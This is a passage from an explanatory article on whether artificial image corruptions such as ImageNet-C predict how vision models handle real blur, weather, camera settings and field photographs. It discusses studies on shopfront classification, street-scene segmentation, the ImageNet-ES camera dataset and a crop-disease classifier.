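The size of the improvement carried over to real blur much less well. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix, each used alone, also kept less than half of their gains, while the larger network and the extra pretraining kept almost two thirds of theirs. AugMix was four points better than ResNet-152 on simulated blur but no better on real blur. The augmentation methods may succeed on simulated blur partly because their edits resemble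 ImageNet-C's corruptions.

The real photographs can't be used to measure how much blur lowers accuracy, because the collection has no sharp photographs of the same scenes. The real and simulated sets also contain different photographs and classes, so the lower error on real blur (58.7%, against 65% on simulated blur) doesn't mean that real blur is easier. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the four networks with scores between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied.

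#### Shops in France

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". That claim is broad for a dataset that covers one kind of damage, and their other datasets show how much it leaves out.

One of these datasets contains Google Street View images of shopfronts in 20 categories, such as bakery and pharmacy. The researchers trained networks on images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then changed one condition at a time.

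| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | Images from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

The figures are error rates. Images from an older camera barely changed the error rate, but it roughly doubled on images from France, where buildings and shopfronts look different. DeepAugment, one of the best methods on ImageNet-C, had higher error than ordinary training in every column. Testing on blur, noise and weather can't show whether a classifier will fail on unfamiliar buildings.

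Results were similar for photographs of clothing with changes in garment size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion. AugMix raised the average score under these changes from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score without them slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4.

### Does resemblance explain the disagreement?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when a real corruption resembles an artificial one, and that the two teams disagree because they used different data. Real blur resembles the artificial blur in ImageNet-C, but a new photograph of an ordinary scene doesn't resemble any of the corruptions there. The suggestion also fits the shopfront results, but Mintun and colleagues didn't test it on real corruptions.

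Their measure of similarity would be hard to apply to most real corruptions because it compares a network's responses to a picture before and after the change, and a photograph taken in fog rarely has a matching one taken in clear air. Researchers can create matching photographs by photographing the same picture under different conditions, as a later experiment with real cameras did.

Augmentation can also help with images that look little like the distorted training images, so visual resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on these renditions from 63.9% to 53.2% and barely changed its error on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues think that distorting the training images makes a network rely less on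 texture, which would help because renditions have unusual textures. Taori and colleagues found that the same combination scored 11.2 points above their trend line on these renditions. The two teams therefore agree that augmentation can help with some natural shifts, and disagree mainly about how typical such cases are.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

Weather allows a closer comparison because ImageNet-C includes artificial snow and fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel instead of giving the whole picture one label. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain and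 snow and at night.

The usual score for segmentation compares the area that a model assigns to a class with the area that truly belongs to it:

intersection over union = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area).

If 100 pixels show a car, and a model marks 80 of them along with 20 that belong to the road, it scores 80/120, or 67%. The mean over all classes is called mIoU.

For each comparison, Agnihotri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores on artificial and real images. The last column below is an estimate of how often the artificial test would put two randomly chosen models in the right order. It assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which case

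share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.76 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 59% |

Guessing would order half of the pairs correctly. The 0.76 in the top row is the correlation between the models' average scores, not an average of the correlations below it. Averaging over many corruptions can hide that some of them predict poorly.

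The weak result for night is not surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The result for fog is more of a problem for the benchmark, because artificial fog is meant to imitate real fog. One likely cause is that ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, but with 15 corruptions to choose from, one may match well by chance, so this result should be checked on other data.

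Artificial snow was the best predictor even though, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out, it looks different from real snow to a person. Mintun and colleagues measure similarity inside a network, so this finding doesn't contradict their explanation. So a developer can't tell by looking at an artificial corruption whether it is a good substitute for a real one.

#### The worst-corruption score

Agnihotri and colleagues also give each model a score based only on the corruption it handles worst:

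GAM₃ = the lowest mIoU over the 15 corruptions at severity 3.

GAM stands for "generalization ability measure". The team computed this score only at severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The worst-corruption accuracy used for classifiers, by contrast, averages over severities.

GAM₃ correlated slightly better than the mean with performance on ACDC, but the two scores also correlated very strongly with each other, so the small difference is little reason to prefer one over the other. The corruption that hurt a model most was not necessarily the one that resembled the real weather, so GAM₃ may predict well simply because it identifies models that are fragile in general.

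### What a correlation leaves out

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to collect images of real bad weather. This goes too far even if only ranking matters, since a correlation of 0.76 would still leave nearly a quarter of pairs of models in the wrong order. The correlation is also not enough for someone who needs to know how accurate a model will be.

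Suppose three models go through an artificial snow test and are then used in two cities:

| Model | Artificial snow | Real snow, city 1 | Real snow, city 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 45% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 64% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 62% |

The correlation between artificial and real snow is exactly 1 in both cities, yet model A scores 45% in one and 66% in the other. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. A forecast needs both of these numbers:

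expected real score = a + b × artificial score.

In city 1, a is −25 and b is 1. In city 2, a is 52 and b is 0.2. Working out a and b requires testing several models on real images from the place in question.

Even with the right line, individual models will be above or below it. If the models' real scores have a standard deviation of s, the typical error of the forecast is about

s × √(1 − r²).

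If the models' real scores have a standard deviation (s) of 8 points, predicting them from artificial scores gives a typical error of about 4 points when the correlation is 0.87, 5 points when it is 0.76 and 7.7 points when it is 0.27. At 0.27, using the artificial scores is hardly better than predicting the average real score for every model.

Part of the 0.76 may also come from differences in general quality, because a model that is good at recognising streets will tend to do well in both real and artificial weather. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, without subtracting what clean performance would predict. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean performance before calculating their 0.24, so the two figures measure different things. A correlation of raw scores shows whether the test can identify the better model. To show that it adds anything to a test on clean images,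 the researchers would need to account for clean performance.

#### From segmentation to classification

Classifiers may not show the same correlations, because they differ from segmentation networks in design and training objectives. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, cites these differences in warning that findings about classifiers might not carry over to segmentation.

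Segmentation models and classifiers also fail in different ways. When fog hides the far end of a street, a segmentation model loses points for every distant car and pedestrian it misses, while a classifier labeling a bus in the foreground may not be affected. mIoU also weights all classes equally, including small or rare ones, so a segmentation model that mislabels a few thin poles can lose many points even if it gets most of the picture right.

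The correlation between artificial and real-world results also depends on the mix of models tested. In tests on another dataset, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that segmentation models built on transformers withstood corruption significantly better than those built on convolutional networks. If a study includes both kinds, the gap between them can produce a high correlation even when the artificial test can't rank two similar transformers.

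### Photographing the same pictures with a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, created damage with a camera instead of a program. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied three camera settings:

- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light. Raising it brightens the picture but can add noise.
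- Shutter speed, which controls how long light reaches the sensor. A slow shutter brightens the picture and blurs moving objects.
- Aperture, the size of the lens opening. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Because the picture on the screen stays the same, a difference in accuracy between two settings must come from the light or the camera.

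#### Augmentation that helped only in the artificial test

Baek and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on several sets of images and tested the resulting models on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C and the camera images. All three tests used the same 200 classes. The "simple edits" change colours and reduce the number of shades.

| Training images | Original photographs | ImageNet-C | Real camera |
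|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With simple edits, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by camera images, no edits | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced by camera images, all edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding all the edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but lowered it on the camera images by half a point. The half-point loss could easily be chance, because the camera test uses only 1,000 different pictures, but the gain on ImageNet-C clearly did not carry over. A developer who used ImageNet-C to choose between the two training methods would have wrongly expected a large improvement on the camera images.

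Training on camera images raised accuracy on the camera test by 6.2 points, but those networks no longer count as trained on clean data. Although training and testing used different pictures and exact settings, the screen, the room and the type of damage were the same.

In another comparison by Baek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual camera settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They list the augmented network as having also trained on a much larger set of images, so the 11-point gain can't be credited to augmentation alone.

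#### Accuracy depends on the setting

Accuracy in the camera test also varied widely with the camera settings, so no single figure describes the loss in "real conditions". With the lamps on, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst, on photographs of the same pictures. The next table covers five of the 11 models tested.

| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
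|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The two EfficientNets have nearly the same accuracy on the original photographs but differ by more than ten points under automatic exposure. Clean accuracy still roughly predicts how the models rank.

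Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most models, probably because cameras have trouble judging the exposure for a bright screen in a dark room. The last column overstates performance because the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the test results. Some of the photographs that the network classified best looked too pale to a person, and some that looked clear were among those it classified worst. A person judging photographs by eye could therefore miss conditions that cause a network to fail.

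ImageNet-C changes one property of an image at a time, but a camera setting often changes several. Raising the ISO makes a picture both brighter and noisier, and a network that tolerates each change separately may not tolerate the combination. ImageNet-ES also misses some real conditions because its photos are of pictures on a screen. Those pictures are flat and still, so a wide aperture can't blur the background behind an object and a slow shutter can't blur a moving one. The screen also emits light, so the lamps have less effect than they would on a real object.

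A follow-up dataset deals with the last problem. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) took 192,000 photographs of subjects that don't emit light, under six lighting arrangements. They used the dataset to test Lens, a method that takes several photographs at different camera settings and keeps the one for which the classifier gives its top answer the highest probability. Lens improved accuracy by up to 47.58% without changing the model. ImageNet-C can't be used to evaluate methods like Lens because it has no photographs of the same subject at different camera settings.

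### A crop-disease classifier

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network for farmers to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd on a phone. It correctly classified 99.57% of 1,870 clean test images from 12 classes. No field test exists, but they also applied five artificial corruptions to the same images, at five severities each.

| Corruption | Average accuracy over five severities | Accuracy at the strongest setting |
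|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91.85% | 67.81% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.40% | 64.06% |
| Lower brightness | 65.88% | 23.21% |
| Noise | 63.37% | 20.16% |
| Higher brightness | 56.40% | 23.85% |

Guessing would score about 8%. Higher brightness did the most harm on average, and even its mildest setting lowered accuracy to 90.21%. At the strongest setting, noise and lower brightness did slightly more harm, so which corruption is worst depends on the severity.

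Mandal and colleagues trace the weakness to how they took the photographs. They collected diseased plants from farms and photographed them with two phones, against a uniform background and out of direct sun. They also evened out brightness between sessions. The training images included copies with slightly altered contrast, but none with altered brightness. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because they also discarded blurred photographs, and the network still handled moderate blur well. They suggest that moderate blur leaves the texture of the diseased areas intact.

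The test shows users what kind of failure to expect. The network's accuracy depends heavily on a photograph's exposure, so before anyone uses it on a farm, the developers could add brightness changes to the training images or have the app request another photograph when the first is too bright.

The 23.85% accuracy at the strongest brightness setting does not predict accuracy on farms. If a tenth of farmers' photographs were that bright and the rest were like the clean test images, accuracy would be about 92%. If half were that bright, it would be about 62%. The artificial test doesn't measure how often farmers take overexposed photographs, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

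Field photographs would also differ in ways that a change of brightness doesn't imitate. Sunlight can put glare on one part of a leaf and deep shadow on another, while the phone's automatic exposure may correct some of the overall brightness. The picture may include soil, other plants or a hand, and the leaf may have a disease outside the 12 classes. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured accuracy with field lighting, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden leaves, and that a test on real field images remains to be done.

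Their results on two other Bangladeshi datasets, 98.71% and 99.05%, don't replace that test because the researchers retrained the network on each dataset. The scores show that the design works on other collections, but not whether the original trained network does. A quick check would be to run the original network, without retraining, on the other radish dataset's photographs of healthy leaves and flea beetle damage, since both datasets include these classes.

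Without field data, Mandal and colleagues can't be sure which training settings to use. In a separate experiment, removing data augmentation raised accuracy on the clean test images from 99.04% to 99.20%, a difference of three images. They still kept the augmentation because they expect photographs from farms to vary more than their own, but only a test on such photographs would show whether it helps.
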